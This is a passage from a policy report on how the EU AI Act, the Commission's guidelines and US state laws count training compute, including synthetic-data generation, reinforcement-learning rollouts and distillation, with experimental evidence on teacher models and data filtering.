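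There is better evidence for this kind of growth. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which it assumes was the base model. In 2025, it estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four to five times a year.

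Reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every few months. Starting from a tenth of pre-training compute, it would catch up within months and then multiply the total cost of each new model. On the assumptions used for Beam, reinforcement learning took 22 to 45 per cent as much FLOP as pre-training. This is well above Epoch AI's estimate for o1, but far below what that growth rate would have produced by 2026. The largest laboratories' share may be higher, because they had more money than Reflection AI.

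Cursor, a maker of coding software, appears to have gone further. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. This is a second-hand account from a marketing firm, and the comparison does not separate rollouts from updates. Composer 1.5 also started from an existing base model, and a specialised coding model may not be typical.

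The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If that is right, the compute added between these models went mainly into post-training. But this is an analyst's account, and it gives no FLOP figures for pre-training or post-training.

The newsletter Signal to Noise puts post-training at 80 per cent of the compute for training leading models. It contrasts this with January 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that every company was still spending only a small amount on reinforcement learning. Both claims could be true because they are a year apart, but Amodei was talking about money, and the estimates for Beam show how far chip spending can diverge from FLOP. None of the other evidence here supports an industry-wide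 figure as high as 80 per cent.

Spending data gives some idea of how much closed laboratories leave out. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and other research, and the companies did not itemise it. If a tenth of the rest of OpenAI's spending went on synthetic data, that would nearly equal its spending on final runs.

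These shares are also hard to convert into FLOP. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 per cent in the body of the article and 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix. The number of operations from the same chip budget could therefore differ several-fold, depending on which range is more accurate.

When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Reflection AI has since published far more about its rollouts. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, outsiders still don't know how many parameters are active, how many tokens were generated and discarded, or how many times the models trained on the tokens that were kept. Epoch AI's estimates of total training compute add pre-training to post-training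 but exclude synthetic data generation, so readers can't tell from them whether that generation is growing.

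## What laws and official guidance count

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The article doesn't specify what this total covers. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, includes the compute for everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

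A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. The detailed counting rules come from an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the act, and it has said it will apply its own reading. A developer could argue in court for a narrower count, though the recital would make it hard to leave out generated data altogether.

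The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU amended the act in July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on certain image generators, but no change to the compute tests. The July 2025 guidelines were still on the Commission's website in August 2026.

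### The Commission's counting rules

Under the Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what developers should include and what they may leave out.

| Use of compute | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Passes that directly contribute to updating the model's weights | Yes |
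| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Data-generation experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and value models | No |
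| Evaluations and safety tests that do nothing to improve the model | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The Commission counts the compute used to generate rejected samples. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer had to generate them to find those 10. Including rejected samples makes a large difference in the earlier arithmetic, where rejected text accounted for most of the compute.

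The exemption for failed experiments covers compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it. Suppose a team tests a new way of writing mathematics problems, finds the results poor and deletes them. The team may have learned to try something else, but no sample from the test helped to select the training data, so the compute doesn't count.

Some cases fall between rejected samples and failed experiments. For example, a model might attempt a hard problem 50 times without success, after which the developer drops the problem and trains on others. The Commission doesn't discuss this case, but the 50 attempts look more like rejected samples, because they were part of the same production run as the successful attempts and the developer could not have known in advance which problems would fail.

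The general rule would probably count the compute used for a profiling pass, which shows the developer which questions are worth training on. A profiling pass resembles an evaluation, but the Commission exempts evaluations only when they are purely diagnostic, and the results of a profiling pass determine what the model trains on.

The exemption covers training reward models, value models and distillation teachers, but not running them. The Commission does not specifically address the compute used to run a reward model to grade answers, but it appears to count because grading contributes to the finished model's capabilities. The same reasoning applies to a teacher that supplies probabilities for existing text, since the student needs the teacher's forward passes to train on those probabilities, even though the teacher generates no new tokens.

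Under the memory exemption, an update that takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token because of recalculation counts as only 6. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a model reprocesses the history of a long rollout after receiving new weights. That work also repeats earlier calculations, but it does so to replace outdated results and saves no memory.

By the earlier estimates, Beam's pre-training and reinforcement learning come to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the model processes each rollout token once. If it processes each rollout token five times and all of that work counts, the total rises to 4.8 × 10²⁴. Both totals are below half the EU threshold, so whether the extra processing counts wouldn't change Beam's status, but it could change the status of a model with a larger reinforcement-learning run.

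The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Developers often run models with less precise numbers, which can save time and memory during generation without reducing its contribution to the legal total.

The rule also doesn't depend on who owns the chips. If a developer trains on text from another company's model, the forward passes that produced the text are still part of making the training data. The developer may be unable to find out how large that model is, so it may have to use a rough estimate.

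### Applying the rules to the example

In both invented examples, the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens. The student trains on all of them in the first example, and on 1 trillion of them plus ordinary text in the second.

| Case | Compute that counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First example, private data | Student's training and all generation | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| Second example, private data | Student's training and all generation | 1.18 × 10²⁵ |
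| Second example, kept data public, all generation exempt | Student's training | 3.84 × 10²⁴ |
| Second example, kept data public, rejected samples still count | Student's training and rejected samples | 1.10 × 10²⁵ |
| Second example, private data, student built from the teacher's weights | Student's training, all generation and the teacher's training | 4.78 × 10²⁵ |

With private data, both students exceed the threshold, though neither would from its own training compute alone. The compute used to train the teacher does not count toward their totals. The teacher's own training compute exceeds the threshold, so its developer has to treat it as a model with systemic risk if it places the teacher on the EU market.

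Publishing synthetic data could change whether the compute used to generate it counts toward the threshold. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to a company that generated the data itself, but the exemption makes no exception for such a company. It also doesn't specify when the data must become public or how long it must stay available.

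A developer who publishes only the selected 1 trillion tokens might claim the exemption for the compute used to generate all 10 trillion. The Commission's example supports this reading. If a developer had to generate 100 samples to obtain 10, the compute for all 100 produced the 10 that are now public. But the other 9 trillion tokens are still private, and the Commission tells developers to count discarded data. Under that stricter reading, publication would remove only 8 × 10²³ FLOP from the total, and the student would stay above the threshold. Some experts would exempt reusable data whether or not the developer publishes it, but that is a separate argument about the purpose of the count.

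The last row follows from the rule on combined weights. If the developer makes the student by removing parts of the teacher's network and continuing to train what remains, the student starts with weights from the teacher, so the teacher's training counts. If the student instead starts with random weights and learns only from the teacher's text, the teacher's training doesn't count. The two students might end up with similar abilities even though their legal totals differ by a factor of four.

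The compute used to generate a dataset can also count toward more than one model's total. The Commission asks whether a model trained on the data, and it has no rule for dividing the compute among several models. If DeepSeek's six distilled models all used the same private traces, all the compute used to generate those traces would seem to count toward each model. The amount was too small to matter in that case, but a large synthetic dataset could put several models over the threshold.

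### Forecasting and contesting the total

Developers must estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If they expect to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures and a description of how they made it. For a model that depends on synthetic data, the estimate must account for how much text the teacher model will generate and how much of it the developer will reject, neither of which is certain in advance. A developer who expects to stay below the threshold must still monitor compute use throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the forecast proves wrong.

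Reinforcement learning makes such a change more likely because most of its rollouts take place after pre-training. A developer might plan a run totaling 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then find that the model solves fewer tasks than expected. Extra attempts could take the total over the threshold without any additional weight updates.

Exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can challenge by showing, for example through benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, along with other evidence about the model's abilities. The developer of the student model in the second example would have reasonable grounds for a challenge, since the model's total is only 18 per cent above the threshold and rejected text accounts for 61 per cent of that total. But the developer bears the burden of proof,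 and making the challenge doesn't suspend its duties.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Recital 111 lists the quality and size of the training dataset among the criteria. A small student model trained on data from a very capable teacher could therefore come under the stricter duties, even though the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the threshold. Designation requires a decision about each model, so it is slower and less predictable than a numerical test.

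### The lower EU test

The EU uses a different count to decide whether a model is general-purpose. In the Commission's view, a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. For this test, training compute includes only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count, whether the data is public or private.

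Most models trained on large amounts of synthetic data pass this test even under the narrower count. Phi-4's pre-training took about eight times the required compute, and both students in the invented examples used more than 20 times the required amount. The narrower count matters for very small models. For example, a model with 500 million parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10²² FLOP for its updates. Even if a teacher used another 10²⁴ FLOP to write the training text, the model would still be below 10²³ FLOP under the Commission's definition.

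The figure of 10²³ FLOP is an indication, so a capable model below it can still qualify as general-purpose, and a narrow model above it may not. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) had proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure in the final version after deciding that many of the smaller models in its sample were research projects and unrepresentative of the models the law should cover.

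Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, also notes a change in how the Commission treats later training by the same company. Under the draft, a company's own modification could create a new model if it used enough compute. In the final version, everything the company does after the main pre-training run, including work after release, is part of the same model.

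This makes the cumulative count grow with each new round of training. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share one base, the EU would appear to treat them as stages of a single model, and the private rollouts from each stage would add to the same total.

The treatment of distilled models is less settled. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the rules as counting the original model's compute for its distilled and quantised variants. That makes sense for quantisation, which stores the same weights with less precise numbers. For distillation, this interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Commission's explicit exemption for compute used to train the teacher model, at least when the student starts with new weights. The Commission adds to the confusion by listing distillation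 among the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

### Companies that modify another developer's model

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, both amounts appear to be measured as update compute. For a model above it, the Commission's definition uses cumulative compute, which includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

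Suppose the updates used to train a model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company then modifies the model, using 6 × 10²³ FLOP for updates and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate rollouts. The company's updates are 20 per cent of the original model's compute, which is below the one-third threshold. If the rollouts also counted, the share would be 87 per cent.

The same kind of work could have the opposite result for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit for modifiers is 10²⁵. A company that uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for updates, which is well under the limit, and another 7 × 10²⁴ to generate private data reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ and takes on the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

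Cursor's reported training of Composer 1.5 shows why this could matter in practice. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training the original model, and the developer trained on one rollout token in ten, updates would account for only 23 per cent of the reinforcement-learning compute. If only updates counted, the developer could double the total compute of a model below the systemic-risk threshold without meeting the one-third test.

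A company that modifies a model may be unable to find out or estimate the original model's compute. It then compares the compute it used for the modification with one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, or one-third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The European Commission expects most modifications to fall below the threshold. A company that exceeds it generally has to document only its own changes and new training data, but if the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the modified model's risks.

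### Inference before and after release

Recital 111 explicitly includes synthetic data generation, which is technically inference. This seems to conflict with Ansari's argument that training-compute rules take no account of inference.

Ansari's criticism is consistent with Recital 111 if "inference" means running a finished model for its users. The recital covers activities intended to improve a model before deployment, so compute used to write private training data for a successor counts toward the successor's training total, while compute used to serve customers adds nothing to the model's own total. The criticism therefore applies to how the EU treats use of a finished model, but the EU does not ignore all inference.

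Customer conversations that a company later trains on are harder to classify. The Commission counts forward passes "used to generate the data", which could include the original answers. The recital refers to activities intended to improve the model, which suggests excluding those answers because they were generated to serve customers. Excluding them fits the law's wording better, but it would also let a company exclude the compute used for data that it could have produced at its own expense.

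The recital's phrase "prior to deployment", taken literally, excludes training done after release and the data made for it, but the Commission tells developers to keep monitoring compute after release. The Commission's broader approach avoids giving developers a reason to release a weak version early and do most of the training afterwards. However, it departs further from the text, so a developer might have a better chance of challenging it successfully.

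### Definitions in the United States

American laws have given much less detail. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The order didn't specify which operations counted toward the total, or whether fine-tuning was included. It also didn't mention generating training data or set a separate rule for distilled models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

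California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Its definition is more specific than the federal one, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The law doesn't mention synthetic data and has no separate clause for distillation.

The definition's reference to reinforcement learning gives a reasonable basis for counting rollouts, because a model can't be trained this way without attempting tasks. The compute a separate teacher model uses to generate text before the student's training begins is less likely to fit the definition, because it is used outside the student's training run and doesn't modify an earlier version of the student.

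Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to update a model and 4 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data. If the generated data is rollouts for reinforcement learning, the total is arguably 1.1 × 10²⁶, and California's law applies. If it is text for pre-training, the developer could argue that only the updates count and that the model is below the threshold. The EU would count both kinds of generation, provided the data is private.

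The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and had a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from those models if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The bill defined distillation broadly enough to include training on a larger model's output. It did not mention generating synthetic data as part of the operation count.

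The clause made the student's status depend on its teacher, so nobody had to add the teacher's operations to the student's total. It would have had no effect in the invented examples because the teacher's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below 10²⁶. With a teacher above that level, it could have covered a student whose own training was far too small to qualify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The June clause therefore shows one way to write a distillation rule, but it isn't a reliable guide to the amended act.

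| Rule | Generating training data | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | Included if the data is private | Teacher's training excluded |
| EU, 10²³ FLOP | Excluded | No separate clause in the test |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| California's SB 53 | Unmentioned, but reinforcement learning included | Unmentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Unmentioned | Separate clause for students of covered models |

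## Whether generation compute predicts capability

Regulators use training compute as a rough forecast of what a model will be able to do. The main argument for counting generation compute is that running a teacher model, a search or a batch of rollouts can make the finished model more capable, just as updating its weights can, so a total that leaves this compute out should be a worse forecast. Leaving it out also lets developers lower the total by moving work from updates to generation, perhaps with little loss of capability.

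Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations in which training compute predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk. The link between compute and capability is strongest for pre-training. For later stages, Erben and colleagues report only a weak correlation between compute and average performance across many tasks, and no reliable one for individual tasks.

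There is good evidence that training on generated data can raise capability. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model learned from answers it had generated itself. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training, but this figure appears to exclude the compute used to generate the data.

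### Moving work out of the count

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute with the same architecture and training method gets a weaker model. This holds only if the count includes all the compute that contributes to the model's capability. If it includes only the compute used for weight updates, a developer can reduce the counted compute without reducing the total.

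Suppose a developer plans to train a 200-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The developer could instead use 5 trillion of those tokens and add 2 trillion synthetic tokens, selected from 9 trillion that an earlier model of the same size generates.

| | Ordinary text only | Ordinary and synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 7 trillion |
| Update compute | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
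| Generation compute | 0 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Both plans use the same amount of compute, but counting only the compute used for training updates would put the second below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The two models would be equally capable only if 2 trillion selected tokens could replace 5 trillion ordinary ones, and there is no general conversion rate between the two. A developer might still accept a slightly weaker model to avoid the extra duties.

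Developers already make similar trades to save compute, as *sGPO* does, and an update-only threshold would add a legal reason to do the same.

Counting generation would also give a developer close to the threshold a reason to avoid extensive search or heavy filtering. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds push developers toward methods that use less compute, which could discourage research on compute-intensive methods that might prove useful later.

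### The case for counting only pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute and objected to the EU's wider definition. Researchers had fitted scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, to pre-training runs, so there was no comparable evidence for a total that included later stages. Later stages also used little compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much as pre-training, and the most they knew of was 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. Because many companies fine-tune the same model, often repeatedly, measuring every version would burden far more developers.

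They accepted estimates that later improvements can have as much effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but preferred to allow for this by setting the threshold lower. If later improvements are typically equivalent to a fivefold increase, for example, a regulator concerned about models at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could set the threshold at 10²⁵.

Reinforcement learning has grown so much that the claim that later training stages use relatively little compute no longer holds. The earlier estimates of its compute range from a fifth of that used in pre-training for R1-Zero to reportedly more than that used in pre-training for Composer 1.5. Heim is also a co-author of the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which says that a year earlier they probably wouldn't have predicted DeepSeek's shift toward post-training. It proposes counting all computation that contributes directly to updating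 the final weights, including data generation that depends on the model's current state.

Measuring every small fine-tune is still impractical, but that doesn't justify excluding a developer's own reinforcement learning, because a run that uses thousands of chips for weeks is planned and budgeted, as pre-training is. The EU's one-third test also exempts most companies that modify someone else's model.

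The point about scaling laws has held up better. Researchers have since fitted formulas for distillation and for some kinds of synthetic data, but each formula covers a particular combination of teacher, student and data, and none gives a general rule for adding generation compute to pre-training compute.

The 2024 argument also doesn't cover synthetic text for pre-training, such as phi-4's. The small size of fine-tuning runs doesn't justify ignoring the compute used to generate that text, and it is unclear whether a rule limited to pre-training would count that compute.

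### Unequal returns per FLOP

Even a complete compute total can be a poor guide to capability if some operations improve a model far more than others. Epoch AI and co-writers from Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025 by comparing GPT-4o with o1-high, the reasoning model apparently built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably used little compute compared with GPT-4o's pre-training, and they argued that using the same amount for more pre-training would barely have changed the scores.

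The comparison overstates the effect of training because o1-high also uses more compute for each answer. The same problem affects R1-Zero, whose answers grew longer during training. Both examples also involve a first round of reasoning training on a strong base model. Later rounds, or training on weaker base models, could produce much smaller gains.

Still, the returns are clearly unequal, and counting generation does little to correct for this. If o1's extra training took 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and a quarter of that was generation, leaving out the generation would lower the model's total by only about 2 per cent. With or without generation, o1's total would be only slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

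A threshold could cover a less capable model and miss a more capable one. Suppose one developer uses 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training alone, and another uses 8 × 10²⁴ on pre-training and 1.6 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, including all the rollouts. The first model is above the EU's threshold. The second, with a total of 9.6 × 10²⁴, is below it, although it would probably be much better at mathematics and programming.

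### Weighted counts

A regulator could try to correct for unequal returns by giving each kind of compute a weight. The simplest version has one weight, w:

weighted total = pre-training compute + w × later training compute

Setting w requires estimating how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement. The 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler cite is for post-training improvements in general, but it suggests how widely the estimate could vary.

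| Later training, relative to pre-training | Weight if worth 5 times the compute | Weight if worth 20 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 190 |
| 20% | 20 | 95 |

For example, if later training uses 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training and is worth a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, that 10 per cent must count as four times the original pre-training compute, so w is 40. The weight would also differ between subjects, since reasoning training may improve mathematics enormously but do little for a test of factual knowledge. Epoch AI adds that the stages interact, since the benefit of reasoning training could depend on the strength of both the base model and the reward model.

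The effects of rollouts and updates are especially hard to measure separately because the model improves only when the developer uses the rollouts to update it. Any division of the improvement between the two would be arbitrary.

Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about helper models, such as those that write or grade training data. Even if an experiment proved that a helper had improved the final model, there would be no reliable way to convert that improvement into an amount of compute. They report that the preference tuning used for Tülu raised an average score from 58.2 to 61.2. For Tülu 405B, this stage used about one eighty-thousandth of the original model's training compute, so its compute would have to be multiplied by about 800 to add 1 per cent to the total.

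Weights would also give developers an incentive to relabel training stages. If w were 40, calling a stage "continued pre-training" instead of "reasoning training" would cut its contribution to the total by a factor of 40.

An unweighted total may still be good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute, and Erben and colleagues want thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An unweighted total works best for this when the leading developers divide their compute in similar ways.

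### Small and large teachers at equal compute

Controlled experiments test generation compute more directly, because researchers can hold it fixed and change how they use it. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared training data generated by two Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. The smaller model has a third as many parameters, so it can write about three times as many answers with the same compute. In the main experiment, it wrote 30 answers to each mathematics problem and the larger model wrote 10. The researchers kept the answers with the correct final result and trained student models on each dataset for a fixed number of steps.

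The smaller model solved slightly more of the problems than the larger one and produced more than twice as many different correct solutions per problem, but its solutions were somewhat more likely to reach the right result through faulty reasoning. Models trained on its data still performed better than those trained on the larger model's data. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy was 5.8 per cent higher for Gemma-7B, 2 per cent higher for Gemma2-9B and 4.3 per cent higher for Gemma2-27B, even though the model that generated the data was a third the size of Gemma2-27B. These are relative gains, so 5.8 per cent would raise a score of 40 to about 42.3.

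The result depended on the conditions. The larger model's data produced better students when each model wrote only one answer per problem, and slightly better ones when the researchers had no answer key. More than 65 per cent of both models' unchecked answers were wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether discarded attempts have value. They trained students on at most one correct answer per problem, and the students did better when the 9B model had made 30 attempts at each problem instead of one. The extra attempts gave the dataset correct answers to more problems. Keeping all the correct answers worked better still, but the benefit of the extra attempts supports counting the compute for rejected samples.

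A second comparison used Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google hasn't published their sizes, so the researchers matched them on price, with 35 answers from Flash for each one from Pro. Gemma-7B's accuracy was 31.6 per cent higher with Flash's data than with Pro's. It was still 19.1 per cent higher with only 5 Flash answers per problem, at about a seventh of the cost. Prices can reflect profit margins as well as compute, so this doesn't show what would happen at equal FLOP. When nobody checked the answers, two of the three student models did better when trained on 5 Flash answers per problem than on 35, possibly because the larger set contained more wrong ones.

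### More answers to the same questions

*When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong et al., 2026) measures how student models improve as a teacher model generates more answers. For each question in fixed sets of 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions, the researchers sampled answers until they had 32 correct ones, then trained students on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this with two teachers and two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives both students' mathematics scores.

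| Teacher | 16 answers per question | 32 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.8% and 36.7% | 42.4% and 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.9% and 34.1% | 33.8% and 34.0% |

Moving from 16 to 32 answers roughly doubles the generation compute. It raised scores by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.1 and by less than 1 point with Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, while Qwen2.5-72B uses all 72 billion. The better data, from DeepSeek-V3.1, may therefore have taken less compute to generate, depending on answer length and the number of failed attempts.

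Guo and colleagues describe the results with a formula:

score = ceiling − A × r^(−α)

Here r is the number of answers per question, and A and α are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The reasoning is that each answer exposes the student to some of the skills it could learn from this teacher and these questions. If a skill has a one in two chance of appearing in an answer, there is only a 6 per cent chance that none of four answers will include it. If the skill has a one in a hundred chance, there is about a 72 per cent chance that none of 32 answers will include it. After the first few answers, most of the remaining gain comes from rare skills, so each additional answer helps less.

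The formula, fitted to results for up to 16 answers, predicted the scores at 32 answers for every pair of teacher and student. This partly supplies the evidence that Heim and Koessler found missing. But the ceiling depends on the teacher and the questions, so the same number of FLOP leads to a different score in each case.

In large datasets, new questions helped more than extra answers to the same questions. Guo and colleagues compared datasets with equal numbers of examples that had either many questions with few answers each or few questions with many answers each. In physics, using the full set of questions was best at every dataset size. In mathematics, it made no difference for small datasets but was better for large ones. More questions also worked better in a similar test on mixed science and engineering questions.

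*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference between training on one answer per question and training on several. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 examples in each test. With science questions, the student's average score across eight benchmarks was 35.5 per cent with one answer per question, 35.8 per cent with four and 35.7 per cent with sixteen. The answers were long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the student may have had more to learn from repeated attempts at the same question, but neither study tests this explanation. Scores generally rose as the datasets grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, so the total amount of data still mattered.

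### Filtering

Filtering raises the generation compute behind each training example, but it doesn't always improve the student model. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and tried several ways of choosing 31,600 of them.

| Selection method | Answers used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31,600 | 41.6% |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1% |
| Answers that a GPT model judged correct | 31,600 | 40.0% |
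| No long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0% |
| None | 63,200 | 41.9% |

Generation compute was the same in every row, apart from the compute used by the filters. The first four students also trained on the same number of examples, yet their scores differed by up to 3.6 points. Randomly selecting half the answers is equivalent to generating half as many, so the developer could have skipped half of the generation and lost almost nothing. Some filters did a little better for programming and science, but none clearly beat using all the answers.

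*In Good GRACEs* (2025) sampled 16 responses from each teacher and found that students learned more from the full set than from the correct responses alone. Filtering out the incorrect responses left a smaller set, which may be part of the reason.

Filtering is probably more valuable for very hard problems. If a model fails 49 times out of 50, training on all its attempts would mean training almost entirely on failures. Generation also takes the most compute for these problems, so the experiments on easier questions may understate the value of generating samples that are later rejected at the frontier.

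### The choice of teacher

A teacher model's size and test scores are poor guides to the value of the data it generates. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers on mathematics questions. Student models trained on data from QwQ-32B averaged 44.2 per cent, compared with 41.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.6 per cent for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which has 14 billion parameters. QwQ-32B was the better teacher even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several benchmarks. The two use similar amounts of compute per token, with about 32 and 37 billion active parameters respectively.

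A strong teacher's advantage can come partly from having more of its answers accepted as training data. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When students trained on all of their teacher's correct answers, those with the stronger teacher did better or about as well. In the two tasks where the advantage was clearest, the stronger teacher had supplied about 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples. The advantage shrank substantially when the researchers used only the examples that both teachers had solved.

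Training on a strong teacher's data can also make a student worse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), Qwen3-8B's performance fell after it trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 or from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, probably because the teachers' text differed too much from what the student would normally produce. When the student and teacher generated the text together, the results were 3.45 per cent better with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.79 per cent better with GPT-OSS.

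Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better data either. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) collected rollouts from models that browse websites. In all six test environments, the teacher completed more tasks with a smaller thinking budget, perhaps because long deliberation led to mistakes in carrying out the task.

The model that writes the questions also matters. *Ask to Distill* (2026) started with a copy of the student and used reinforcement learning to teach it to write useful programming questions. This worked better than having the stronger teacher write them without that training. The resulting student scored about 35 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 33.7 per cent for the teacher. But training the question writer also takes compute, which a count of the forward passes that wrote the final questions would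 exclude.

### From experiments to thresholds

These experiments are tiny compared with the training runs that thresholds are meant to catch. Guo and colleagues generated about 1.6 billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3.1, which works out to roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Most of the student models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and were tested on mathematics, science or programming. Differences of a few points on such tests don't mean much for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten in compute.

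Equal amounts of generation compute can produce unequal results, but this doesn't rule out counting it, since pre-training compute also produces better or worse models depending on the data. The case for counting it depends on whether a total that includes generation predicts capability better than one that leaves it out. Testing this would require both totals and comparable test results for many large models, and developers rarely publish enough to calculate the totals.

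The argument that developers could move work out of the count needs less evidence. It requires only that they can sometimes substitute generation for updates, even if the two aren't equally useful per FLOP. The experiments make this plausible, particularly where extra attempts solve problems that would otherwise be missing from the training data. They also suggest that this substitution would be an unreliable way to evade a threshold, because a developer could generate a lot of text and gain very little from it.

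## Whether reusable data should be left out

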